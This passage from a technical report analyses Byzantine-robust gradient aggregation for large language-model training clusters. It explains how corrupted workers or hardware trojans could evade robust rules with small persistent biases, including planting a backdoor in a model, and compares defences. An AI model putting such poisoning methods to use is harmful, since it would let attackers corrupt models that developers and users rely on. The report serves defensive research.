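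Published results appear to conflict on whether the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean grows with the gradient's dimension, d. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, class both rules as weak because their worst-case error can grow with √d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives a similar result. If a fraction ε of the workers are corrupted and the noise has standard deviation at most σ in any direction, the error of these rules can reach about σ√(εd), while the best rules keep it to about σ√ε. But Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, find that the error of the same two rules does not depend on d.

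The difference comes mostly from how the papers measure noise. Allouah and colleagues compare the error with the total noise over all entries, which also grows with √d, so the factor cancels. The other two papers compare it with the noise in the noisiest direction. This is a stricter test of the rules, but it is the relevant one if an attacker wants to push the model in one direction.

Some newer rules keep the error small by this stricter measure. They find the direction in which the gradients spread out most, remove those that lie far out along it, and repeat. Finding that direction used to take on the order of d² operations per worker, which is impractical when d is in the billions. Lee and colleagues' rule, RandEigen, uses a faster, randomised method and takes roughly nd operations. It was more than 300 times faster than the earlier method on gradients with over 8,000 entries. Their proof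 requires fewer than one worker in twelve to be corrupted, which is at most 10 out of 128, although the rule also worked in experiments with 20% corrupted.

Allouah and colleagues improve the existing rules by first replacing each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, including itself. In the seven-worker example, this turns every honest value into 1.01 and each 10 into 4.68, so the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 1.01. The step works less well when an attacker sends less obvious values, but it still reduces the noise that makes corrupted gradients hard to detect.

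### The geometric median

The median can also be extended to whole gradients. *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) defines the geometric median as the point y with the smallest total distance to all the inputs:

y = argmin Σ ‖y − gᵢ‖

For single numbers this is the ordinary median, so the result in the example is again 1.1. The distances are not squared, and this makes all the difference. With squared distances the answer would be the average, and a gradient twice as far away would pull on it twice as hard. In the geometric median, each gradient pulls equally hard however far away it is, so sending a huge value gains an attacker little. (Centred clipping, a later rule, gets a similar effect by limiting the length of each gradient's pull.)

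No general formula gives the geometric median, so the server approximates it iteratively. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average, weighting each gradient by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. Starting from the plain average of 3.58, the first three passes give 2.26, 1.57 and 1.29. The corrupted values lose weight as the estimate moves away from them. The 2019 version also sets a minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero when a gradient coincides with the estimate.

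Like the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median requires n ≥ 2f + 1 but doesn't take f as a parameter. Lee and colleagues put it in the same weak class because its worst-case error can also grow with √d.

### Computing cost

Krum compares every pair of the n gradients, which takes on the order of n²d operations when each gradient has d entries. The coordinate-wise rules sort n numbers for each entry, which takes about nd log n operations. Bulyan needs no more pairwise distances than Krum if the server computes them once and reuses them, as Damaskinos and colleagues do.

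With 128 workers, Krum takes about 24,000 operations per parameter, and the sort used for trimmed mean or coordinate-wise median takes about 900. Computing the gradient for a frontier model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or almost 100 million per parameter at 16 million tokens per step. Even Krum would therefore add well under 0.1% to the arithmetic if the whole cluster shared the work. This estimate excludes the network traffic needed to move the gradients between chips for comparison.

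Damaskinos and colleagues measured much larger overheads, 19% for Multi-Krum and 43% for Bulyan, without any attack on the system. In their set-up, a single server did all the aggregation.

Faulty hardware sometimes produces infinite and undefined values, which need extra care. Any ordering comparison with NaN is false, so an ordinary sorting routine may leave it anywhere in the list. If it lands in the middle, a program that handles only normal numbers could return NaN as the median. Damaskinos and colleagues wrote their versions of Multi-Krum and Bulyan to handle such values.

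| Rule | What it returns | Must know f? | Workers needed | Computing cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | The gradient closest to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | Yes | 2f + 3 | n²d | Can miss a large error in one entry; uses only one worker's gradient |
| Multi-Krum | The average of the m gradients with the lowest Krum scores | Yes | 2f + 3 | n²d | Can miss a large error in one entry |
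| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value for each entry | No | 2f + 1 | nd log n | Small errors in many entries add up |
| Trimmed mean | The average for each entry without the f highest and f lowest values | Yes | 2f + 1 | nd log n | Small errors in many entries add up; fails if f is too low |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all gradients | No | 2f + 1 | nd per pass | Worst-case error grows with √d; takes several passes |
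| Bulyan | For each entry, the average of the values nearest the median, among gradients that Krum or Multi-Krum selected | Yes | 4f + 3 | n²d | Tolerates only about half as many corrupted workers |

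## What the rules guarantee, and what they cost when nothing is wrong

A rule can do well in one example and badly in another, so researchers try to prove a limit on its error that holds whatever the corrupted workers send. In a cluster with 128 replicas, the proven limits for the best-known rules differ by a factor of more than eight. These limits matter most under attack, but on most days every replica is healthy, and then some rules make training noisier than plain averaging or make it converge to the wrong solution.

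### The robustness coefficient

Most recent papers use a definition from Allouah and colleagues. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n gradients and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the group S)

where ḡ is the average of the gradients in S. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that average. The right side is κ times the group's spread, meaning how far its members typically lie from their own average, squared. The condition has to hold for every group of n − f because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. A smaller κ is better.

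In the seven-worker example, the five honest values have a spread of 0.038. The median's squared error is 0.008, about a fifth of that. The plain average has a squared error of 6.6, or 172 times the spread. The corrupted workers could make that error arbitrarily large, so no finite κ works for the average.

For comparison, κ = 1 corresponds to the server picking one honest gradient at random, which gives an expected squared error equal to the spread.

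Allouah and colleagues proved upper limits on κ for four rules, and showed that no rule can do better than f/(n − 2f). Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, added a rule based on the Huber estimator, which treats nearby gradients as an average would but caps the pull of distant ones. For 128 workers the limits are:

| Rule | Proven limit on κ | f = 2 | f = 12 |
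|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | f/(n − 2f) | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| Huber-type rule | 2f/(n − 3f) | 0.033 | 0.26 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.098 | 0.77 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Krum (version that counts n − f neighbours) | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.1 | 6.7 |

The trimmed mean's limit shrinks towards zero as f does, but the limits for the medians and Krum stay above 4. Part of this difference comes from the rules themselves rather than from loose proofs. Suppose 116 honest workers split evenly between −1 and +1, and 12 corrupted workers send +1. The honest average is 0 and the spread is 1. The +1s outnumber the −1s by 70 to 58, so both medians and Krum return 1, and their κ must be at least 1. The trimmed mean discards 12 values at each end and returns 12/104, or about 0.12. Even a single corrupted worker could tip an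 even split and make the medians and Krum return 1.

The true κ of Krum with f = 12 therefore lies between 1 and 6.7. Bareilles and colleagues have since tightened the best-known bounds for Krum, using a stricter measure of robustness. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in realistic cases.

### Why half is the limit

Suppose 64 of 128 workers send 0 and the other 64 send 1. Either group could be the honest one. In both cases the honest workers agree, so their spread is zero and the definition allows no error. The output would have to be 0 in one case and 1 in the other, but the server receives the same 128 numbers in both, so no formula that uses only the gradients can meet the definition. The server would need other information, such as a trusted recomputation of one worker's result.

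The same argument gives the lower bound on κ when the corrupted workers are a minority. Suppose 116 workers send 0 and 12 send 1. If the 116 are the honest ones, their spread is zero and the rule has to return 0. But the corrupted workers might instead be 12 of those that sent 0. Then the honest average is 12/116, or 0.103, and the honest spread is 0.093. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0107, which is 0.115 times the spread, so κ must be at least f/(n − 2f).

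### What convergence means

A limit on the error of one step leads to a limit on where training ends up. Allouah and colleagues consider workers that each compute an exact gradient over all their own data. After T steps, the method finds parameters at which

‖∇L‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

Here ∇L is the gradient of the honest workers' average loss, and G² is an upper limit on the spread of their exact gradients, which differ only because their data differ. C depends on the starting point and on how sharply the loss curves. The last term shrinks during training, but 4κG² doesn't. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is fairly small. With f = 12, the gradient there could still have length 1.8G for the trimmed mean and 5.2G for Krum.

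Better algorithms can shrink this region but not eliminate it, because for any method there are problems on which the squared gradient stays at least on the order of (f/n)G².

### When workers have different data

An honest worker with unusual data sends an unusual gradient. The server can't distinguish this gradient from a corrupted one, so it may discard information the model needs.

*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three honest workers and one parameter, x. The workers' losses are (x − 1)²/2, (x − 2)²/2 and (x − 10)²/2, so the average loss is lowest at x = 4.33. At x = 2 the gradients are 1, 0 and −8. Their median is zero, so training with the median stops there, although the average gradient is −2.33. To correct this, Chen and colleagues add random noise to every gradient before taking the median. More noise brings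 the median's expected value closer to the average but makes each median less precise.

Different data can also lower the number of corrupted workers that any method can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a fixed limit G fails even for fitting a straight line. In their example, one worker's gradient is θ and the other's is 0, so the gap between them grows without limit as the parameter θ does. They instead let the spread grow with the gradient, up to G² + B²‖∇L‖². The corrupted fraction then has to stay below

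1 / (2 + B²)

When B = 0, the limit is half the workers. In the straight-line example, B = 1, so the limit falls to a third, which means at most 42 of 128 workers can be corrupted instead of 63.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, is the usual remedy. It pulls the honest gradients closer together without moving their average very far, so whichever rule comes next has less spread to deal with. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's κ to at most

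8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With 128 workers and f = 2, this lowers the limit for the coordinate-wise median from 4.1 to 0.65. With f = 12 it hardly helps, lowering the limit from 5.0 to 4.9, and the limit for the trimmed mean gets worse. (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, give the formula with 16 in place of 8, which would be less favourable still.)

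Mixing did far better in experiments than these limits suggest. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 workers, 4 of them corrupted, and gave the honest workers very different mixtures of digits. The table shows each rule's accuracy under whichever of five attacks hurt it most:

| Rule | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
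| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Ordinary training without corrupted workers reached 98% accuracy. For 17 workers and f = 4, mixing raises the proven limit for the coordinate-wise median from about 8 to 23, yet accuracy roughly quadrupled. The formulas show how the error grows with f and n, but their constants are a poor guide to which rule will work best.

Most of this research is about federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a shared model on data that never leaves them, so nobody can shuffle the data among them. The operator of a training cluster, however, chooses which text each replica gets and can shuffle it evenly. Every replica then has the same expected gradient, so G and B are both zero, the error floor 4κG² disappears, and the limit on corrupted workers returns to half.

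Even with shuffled data, the replicas see different text at each step. Li, Liu and Yi (2026) note in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* that this sampling noise alone can make a robust rule's error large. In a cluster, this noise is the main problem, and it occurs even when no worker is corrupted.

### Extra noise with healthy workers

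When every worker is healthy and the gradient noise follows a normal distribution, plain averaging gives the most precise estimate of the true gradient, and a robust rule loses some of that precision. For 128 healthy workers and rules set to f = 12, the table shows how many gradients plain averaging would need to match each rule's precision. The figures are large-sample approximations.

| Rule | Equivalent number of gradients |
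|---|---|
| Average | 128 |
| Geometric median | Nearly 128 |
| Trimmed mean | 121 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 116 | 116 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 81 |
| Bulyan, m = 114 | 61 |
| Krum | About 1 |

The geometric median loses little because, in a space with billions of dimensions, noisy gradients of similar quality all lie at about the same distance from the centre and so get nearly equal weights. Bulyan does worse than the coordinate-wise median because it averages the values closest to the median, so when the median happens to be too high, it drops some low values and keeps some high ones.

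Krum returns one replica's gradient, so with 128 replicas a Llama 3 step would use about 131,000 tokens instead of 16 million, and its noise would be about 11 times as large. Measurements by Aach and colleagues imply that averaging all 128 gradients leaves noise about a fifth as long as the true gradient, while a Krum step would be mostly noise. Merrill and colleagues reported much lower noise scales, which would make the damage milder, but the work of the other 127 replicas would still be wasted.

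The newer filtering rules seem to do little harm in practice. Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2% when nobody attacked, though they tested it mostly on image-recognition tasks much smaller than pre-training a language model.

An operator can make up for extra noise with more data or smaller steps. A systematic error is worse, because it pushes the model in the same direction at every step.

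### Missing the optimum with every worker honest

The median equals the average only when the values are spread evenly around their centre. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved that the difference between the two can make training fail even when no workers are corrupted. On some simple problems, ordinary distributed training finds the optimum, but Krum and both kinds of median fail to converge to it, however many workers there are.

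In the simplest example, each of an odd number of workers sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. In another example, the workers' values follow a distribution with a long upper tail (density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1), which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. As workers are added, the median the server computes approaches 1.26 rather than the mean of 1.5.

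Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on an unbalanced dataset, in which half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, an eighth a third, and so on. They shuffled the images and divided them equally among 16 honest workers. Krum and both medians got stuck at 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. Gradients from those two digits were the majority, so these rules treated the rest as outliers and the model never learned the other eight digits. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem.

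That experiment is an extreme case because each worker used only one image per step. A gradient averaged over many examples is usually closer to a normal distribution, and its median is then closer to its mean. Yin and colleagues' bounds show the same effect. As *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) restates them, the coordinate-wise median's error includes a term proportional to 1/b, where b is the number of examples per worker. Adding workers doesn't reduce this term, but giving each worker more examples does. The trimmed mean's bound has no such term.

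Karimireddy and colleagues think the median and Krum may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches. They warn against using either rule for language tasks, where gradient noise often has a long tail.

### Rare tokens

A language model's input embedding shows the problem clearly, even at 131,000 tokens per replica. The embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's row whenever that token appears in the text. If a token doesn't appear in a replica's share of the batch, the replica's gradient for that row is exactly zero. *Error Feedback Shines when Features are Rare* (2023) describes the same pattern in simpler models, where a worker whose data lack a feature has a zero gradient for it.

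A token that appears once per million tokens of text turns up in about 16 of Llama 3's 128 replicas at each step. The other 112 send zeros for its row of the input embedding table, so the coordinate-wise median of every entry in that row is zero. This happens at every step, so the model never learns the row, even though the token may appear millions of times over the whole run.

The median can change a token's embedding row only if the token appears in at least half of the replicas, which means about once every 190,000 tokens. In practice the token would have to be more common than that, because the replicas that contain it will often disagree about whether an entry should go up or down. Rare words also tend to cluster in a few documents, and so reach fewer replicas. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. If they were all equally common, each would appear once every 128,000 tokens,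 only just often enough. Real text uses some tokens far more than others, so most of the vocabulary probably falls below the threshold.

The trimmed mean has a milder version of the problem. With f = 12, it removes the entire update for any token that appears in 12 or fewer replicas, which is typically the case for tokens rarer than about one in 1.3 million. With f = 2, the corresponding frequency is about one in 8 million. Krum and the geometric median treat each gradient as a whole, so they can still update these rows. If Krum selects a replica that contains the token, it keeps that replica's whole update.

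The median could harm the model's output layer even more. Training raises a token's predicted probability where that token comes next and lowers it slightly everywhere else. For a rare token, most replicas' gradients only lower the probability slightly. The median would tend to keep these small decreases and discard the few large increases, so the model would predict rare tokens less and less.

An operator could use plain averaging for these two tables and the median for everything else, but a corrupted replica could then damage any token's row in the tables.

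### Weaker assumptions in the 2026 theory

Convergence proofs usually assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, with the same L everywhere. Neural networks often break this assumption, because their losses tend to curve more sharply where the gradient is large. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant L with L₀ + L₁ times the length of the gradient. In its method, the server moves a fixed distance in the direction of the aggregated result, so one huge value can't cause a huge step.

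After K steps, the upper limit on the gradient's length is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The second is a floor of 4κζ, where ζ measures the differences between workers' data, and it is zero if the data are evenly shuffled. The experiments included a small GPT model that predicts text one character at a time.

Tao and colleagues also drop the assumption that gradient noise has finite variance, since very large values may be too common for that. In their tests on an image dataset, existing rules with nearest-neighbour mixing lost 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the noise had a heavy tail. Robust rules are designed to handle a minority of bad workers, but heavy-tailed noise makes honest workers produce outliers too. Tao and colleagues add clipping, which shortens gradients that exceed a maximum length,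 and prove that a single run will succeed with high probability. Earlier proofs covered only the average over many runs, which is less useful to someone who can train only once.

Gaucher and colleagues instead treat a robust rule's output as an ordinary gradient with a known maximum error. This lets them reuse existing proofs and faster training methods. Their results require a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

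The floor of zero in the work by Bolatov and colleagues is consistent with the examples in which the median fails with honest workers and shuffled data, because the workers in their setup send momentum instead of their latest gradients. Momentum is a running average of a worker's gradients over many steps, and this averaging reduces both the noise and the lopsidedness. Ordinary momentum settings average over roughly ten steps. That would lower the median's threshold for learning a token from one in 190,000 to around one in 1.9 million, so the model could learn many more tokens but not the rarest.

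The theorem requires a much longer average, over about √K steps, or roughly 1,100 for a run of K = 1.2 million. In that many steps, a one-in-a-million token appears about 140 times in every replica. The oldest gradients in the average were computed with parameters that have since changed. To keep those gradients useful, the theorem requires a very small step size, proportional to K^(−3/4), which a company that wants to finish training quickly is unlikely to accept.

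## Corruption small enough to pass for normal variation

A robust aggregation rule has to accept gradients that differ by the normal amount of sampling noise, because otherwise it would discard gradients from honest workers. An error that is small relative to this noise can therefore go undetected. Let σ be the standard deviation of one gradient entry across the honest workers. If the honest values are normally distributed, a corrupted value 0.1σ from their average is closer to that average than 92% of them are.

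An error this small matters because it can point the same way at every step. The noise in an average of 128 gradients is about 0.09σ per step. Over 100 steps it adds up to only 0.9σ, because random errors partly cancel. If corrupted workers shift the average by 0.1σ in the same direction at every step, the shifts add up to 10σ over the same 100 steps.

### "A Little Is Enough"

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far corrupted workers can move their values from the honest average. The corrupted workers all send the same vector, with every entry z standard deviations from that average. They choose z so that their value becomes the median, which happens when they and the honest workers whose values lie even further out on that side form a majority.

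With 128 workers, a majority is 65. Twelve corrupted workers therefore need s = 53 honest ones beyond them, which leaves 63 of the 116 honest workers on the other side:

Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f) = 63/116 ≈ 0.54, so z ≈ 0.11

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Karimireddy and colleagues give the formula in this form. The preprint by Baruch and colleagues uses (n − s)/n instead, which gives 0.22, but that treats the corrupted workers' values as if they were spread out like those of honest workers, so the lower figure is correct. For one or two corrupted workers out of 128, the formula allows no shift.

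Twelve workers sending enormous values would move the median by 0.13σ, only slightly more than the small error does. Krum also fails to reject the small error, because it gives the best score to a gradient so close to the honest average.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. The larger one had about a million parameters and, without the attack, reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one test, 20% of the 51 workers shifted every entry by 1σ. In another, 24% of the workers shifted entries by at most about 0.2σ to plant a backdoor, which made the model assign any image with a bright square in the corner to one class.

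| Rule | Share of accuracy lost (1σ shift) | Backdoor success (0.2σ shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean (values nearest the median) | 45% | 81% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84% |
| Krum | 66% | 95% |

Plain averaging did best in both tests because the honest majority dilutes a small error. If 12 of 128 workers shift their values by 0.11σ, the average moves by 0.01σ, a tenth as far as the median does. Robust rules limit the effect of large errors but can give small ones more influence than averaging does.

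The accuracy losses are little evidence about a shift of 0.11σ, because they came from a 1σ shift, more than three times what the formula allows for that many corrupted workers. At the noise levels that Aach and colleagues measured, an error of 0.11σ in every entry would be 20% to 30% as long as the true gradient. An error of that size could slow training if it pointed opposite the gradient, but it couldn't reverse it. The backdoor result is more worrying, because its 0.2σ shift is much closer to what 12 corrupted workers out of 128 could introduce undetected.

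The attack is also easier to detect than its reputation suggests. The corrupted gradients are identical to one another, which honest gradients almost never are. They also contain almost no sampling noise, so at the same noise levels they would be less than half as long as honest gradients. Krum and the medians check for neither of these signs. An attacker could avoid both by adding the shift to each corrupted worker's own noisy gradient, but then 12 corrupted workers would move the median by only about 0.01σ.

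### Inner-product manipulation

The usual proofs limit the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest gradients. Xie and colleagues point out that training depends on direction. To lower the loss, the output must be less than 90° from the true gradient, which means their inner product is positive. When the true gradient is small compared with the noise, an output can stay within the proven distance and still point the wrong way.

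In one attack, corrupted workers send the honest average multiplied by −ε. When the aggregation rule is the median, ε can be large. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two corrupted ones send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

An attack on Krum needs a small ε. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three corrupted workers all send −0.1. The corrupted values are identical to one another and close to the lowest honest ones, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

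Xie and colleagues tried this on a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. They corrupted 12 workers when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum, the most that each rule is meant to tolerate. Their training curves show the median failing at both positive values of ε they tried, 0.1 and 10. Krum failed at values up to 1 but withstood 10, because corrupted gradients that large stood out.

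These results are old and come from a small model with nearly half the workers corrupted. Twelve corrupted workers out of 128 could reverse the median's sign only in entries where the true gradient is smaller than about 0.13σ. The update as a whole would probably still point in the right direction for most of a run. The risk grows towards the end of the run, when the true gradient shrinks but the noise remains.

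### Why a rule needs memory

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can fully stop this kind of drift if it processes each step in isolation.

In one situation, every worker is honest and usually sends 0. At each step, a few workers see an unusual example and send −10. These values are real information, like the gradients for rare tokens, so the server should include them in the average. In another situation, the honest workers always send 0, and a few corrupted workers send −10 about as often as honest workers did in the first. The server should ignore those values.

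At any one step, the server receives the same numbers in both situations, so a rule without memory gives the same output in both and is wrong in one of them. The server can tell the situations apart only by tracking which workers send the −10s, because they are different workers each time in the first situation and always the same few in the second.

The proof covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names at each step. That includes Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. On some problems, these rules leave the loss above its minimum by at least an amount on the order of

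(f/n) · V/μ

where V is the total variance of one worker's gradient and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. More training doesn't reduce this error.

Memory helps only if the corrupted workers stay the same. If a different group can be corrupted at every step, the same argument applies to methods with memory too. A defective chip normally stays in its replica, so the assumption is reasonable for accidental faults. But an attacker with altered chips in many replicas could activate them in turn. In that case, f would have to include all those replicas, even those currently returning correct gradients.

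One way to use memory is to keep a list of suspected workers and exclude them. Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent exclusion risky because the server may be wrong about a worker. They also tested Safeguard, a method of this kind, with four of ten workers sending enormous random values. Safeguard removes a worker only from the step after it misbehaves, so it didn't block the first enormous gradients, which ruined the model.

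### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues' own remedy keeps no list. It is worker momentum, the running average that Bolatov and colleagues later used:

1. Worker i computes its gradient gᵢ as usual.
2. It updates its momentum, mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ, where β is between 0 and 1.
3. It sends mᵢ to the server instead of gᵢ.
4. The server combines the momentum vectors with a robust rule and updates the parameters.

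The averaging shrinks an honest worker's noise but not a steady push. The table shows what happens to a push of 0.11σ if the true gradient changes slowly:

| β | Steps averaged, roughly | Noise left in each entry | Push compared with that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 1.5 |

The attacker can stay as well hidden as before by shrinking its push to about 0.025σ with β = 0.9, or 0.008σ with β = 0.99. Momentum therefore reduces the damage a hidden attacker can do by a factor of about 4 or 14, respectively, but it doesn't expose every attacker.

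The theory is also more encouraging than for rules without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with worker momentum, the average squared gradient after T steps is at most on the order of

√(V(1 + f) / (nT))

This shrinks to zero as training continues, but slowly. With f = 12, the formula requires 13 times as many steps to reach a given value as with f = 0, although this is a worst-case limit and actual training may do much better.

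Most optimizers already use momentum, but they apply it after averaging the gradients, when the corrupted gradients have already shifted the average. Worker momentum requires every replica to store its own running average. For Llama 3 405B, that would take 1.6 terabytes per replica in a 32-bit format, or about 13 of the 80 gigabytes on each chip. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, keep the running averages on the server instead. This saves memory on the workers, but the server has to store a full-length vector for each of them.

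### Centred clipping

The server still needs a rule for combining the momentum vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which starts from the previous step's result, v, and limits how far each worker can pull it:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

If mᵢ is within distance τ of v, it counts in full, as it would in an average. If it is further away, the server shortens the difference mᵢ − v to length τ. The server can repeat the calculation from the new v, but once is usually enough.

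The seven values in the earlier example were 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 10 and 10. If v was 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the honest values' differences from v add up to 0.05. Each 10 differs from v by 9, which the server cuts to 0.5. The new result is 1.0 + 1.05/7 = 1.15, compared with 3.58 for the plain average and 1.01 for the average of the honest values.

Clipping limits the effect of large gradient errors. Small errors pass through unchanged, but the honest workers' gradients dilute them, as in an ordinary average. Momentum reduces how large an error can be and still pass for normal variation.

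Centred clipping is not enough on its own. It uses the previous result but doesn't track which worker sent what, so the impossibility proof still applies. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image model, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them corrupted in most tests. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. With momentum, most rules improved, and centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

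The guarantee for centred clipping is much weaker than these results. It applies only when at most 10% of workers are corrupted, which just includes 12 out of 128. With 12 corrupted workers, it allows a squared error of 375 times the average squared distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so the true limit on the error may be far lower.

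### Tests and proofs from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods use worker momentum. Li and colleagues apply the running average twice, which leaves roughly half the variance of a single average but makes the result depend more on old gradients. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee requires a β of at least about 0.9995, which averages over about 1,900 steps. Such a long average, like the one in Bolatov and colleagues' theorem, is hard to reconcile with a fast training run.

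*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) combines worker momentum with Muon, an optimizer that processes each weight matrix as a whole. Its proof shows that, if the step is small enough, the loss falls as long as the error in the combined momentum is less than half the size of the true gradient. The server therefore doesn't have to remove hidden corruption completely.

Not every recent test includes momentum. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, compared nine rules without varying it. They trained a small CIFAR-10 model with ten workers per step, two of them corrupted, and gave the workers very different data. One attack kept the corrupted values within normal variation. The table gives the average accuracy over the course of training for some of the rules:

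| Rule | No attack | Errors within normal variation |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 51.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 45.4% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% |

The attack reduced performance by at most 3.4 percentage points, while performance varied by about 30 points between aggregation rules. Bulyan did better under attack, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. SpectralKrum, the rule that Tripathi and colleagues propose, compares new gradients with the directions of past updates. It offered no consistent advantage against errors that stayed within those directions.

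Evidence on language models is thinner. Lee and colleagues report that their filtering rule, RandEigen, stopped attacks on both language and image models. However, the attacks they plot, including one on a language model, produced gradients much larger than normal, the easiest kind to filter. They warn that an attack that barely biases each step might still succeed. No one seems to have tested a large language model against a small, steady bias, with and without worker momentum, which would be the most useful experiment for a training cluster.

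### Could a circuit inside a chip do this?

The attackers in these experiments fully controlled what each corrupted worker sent. To copy the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, a hardware trojan would need the average and the spread of the honest gradients.

The circuit might be able to estimate both the average and the spread of the gradients. Baruch and colleagues designed their attack to use only the corrupted workers' own data. When an operator shuffles the training text evenly, a corrupted replica's gradients have the same spread as everyone else's, so the circuit could measure that spread over successive steps. The average is harder to estimate. Even if 12 corrupted replicas could pool their gradients, their average would be off by about 0.29σ in each entry, almost three times the intended push, but that error is random and would mostly cancel over time.

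The circuit may not need an estimate. The accidental errors that Ma and colleagues measured were probably far smaller than sampling noise, so a designer could fix the size of the error in advance and keep it well below that noise. For example, the chip could round its results with a slight bias that is always in the same direction, which would require no information about other workers.

But such a bias gives an attacker little control. An arithmetic circuit receives numbers without labels, and it uses the same multipliers for layer outputs and gradients. Software that may be written years after the chip's design is final determines where each parameter is stored in memory. To push one parameter the same way for thousands of steps, the circuit would have to detect each time it was processing that parameter's gradient. Otherwise its errors would partly cancel, or would distort all the gradients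 in a general way that might slow training but wouldn't train the model to behave as the attacker chose.

The attacker would also need many chips in the right places. In Llama 3's main layout, each chip held the gradient for only one of 128 slices of the model. To control every gradient entry in 12 replicas directly, the attacker would need all 1,536 of their chips. If the attacker altered 12 chips at random across the cluster, more than two would rarely hold the same slice, and the formula allows no shift with one or two corrupted workers. An altered chip could also disturb the rest of its replica through the layer outputs it passes on, but the attacker would have much less control over which gradient entries changed.

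A trojan circuit could therefore plausibly add a small, persistent bias, but a precisely aimed attack looks very difficult for a circuit alone. Such an attack would be much easier if the trojan let an outsider run software on the chip, because software can find the gradients in memory and change them directly.

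## Running a robust rule across thousands of accelerators

Textbook robust aggregation needs a server that holds every worker's gradient at once, and no server could receive them fast enough for a frontier cluster. One gradient for Llama 3 405B takes 1.6 terabytes in a 32-bit format, so 128 replicas would send the server 207 terabytes per step. That would take 69 minutes over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, while a whole training step took about six seconds, judging by the GPU speeds Meta reported.

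Clusters avoid this bottleneck with all-reduce, but all-reduce passes on only sums, which aren't enough to compute a median or a Krum score. A robust rule therefore needs a different way to exchange gradients. Each chip would send no more data than it does now, but the exchange would use more memory and put more load on long-distance links. The operator would also have to decide which chips to trust with the aggregation.

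### Swapping pieces instead of summing them

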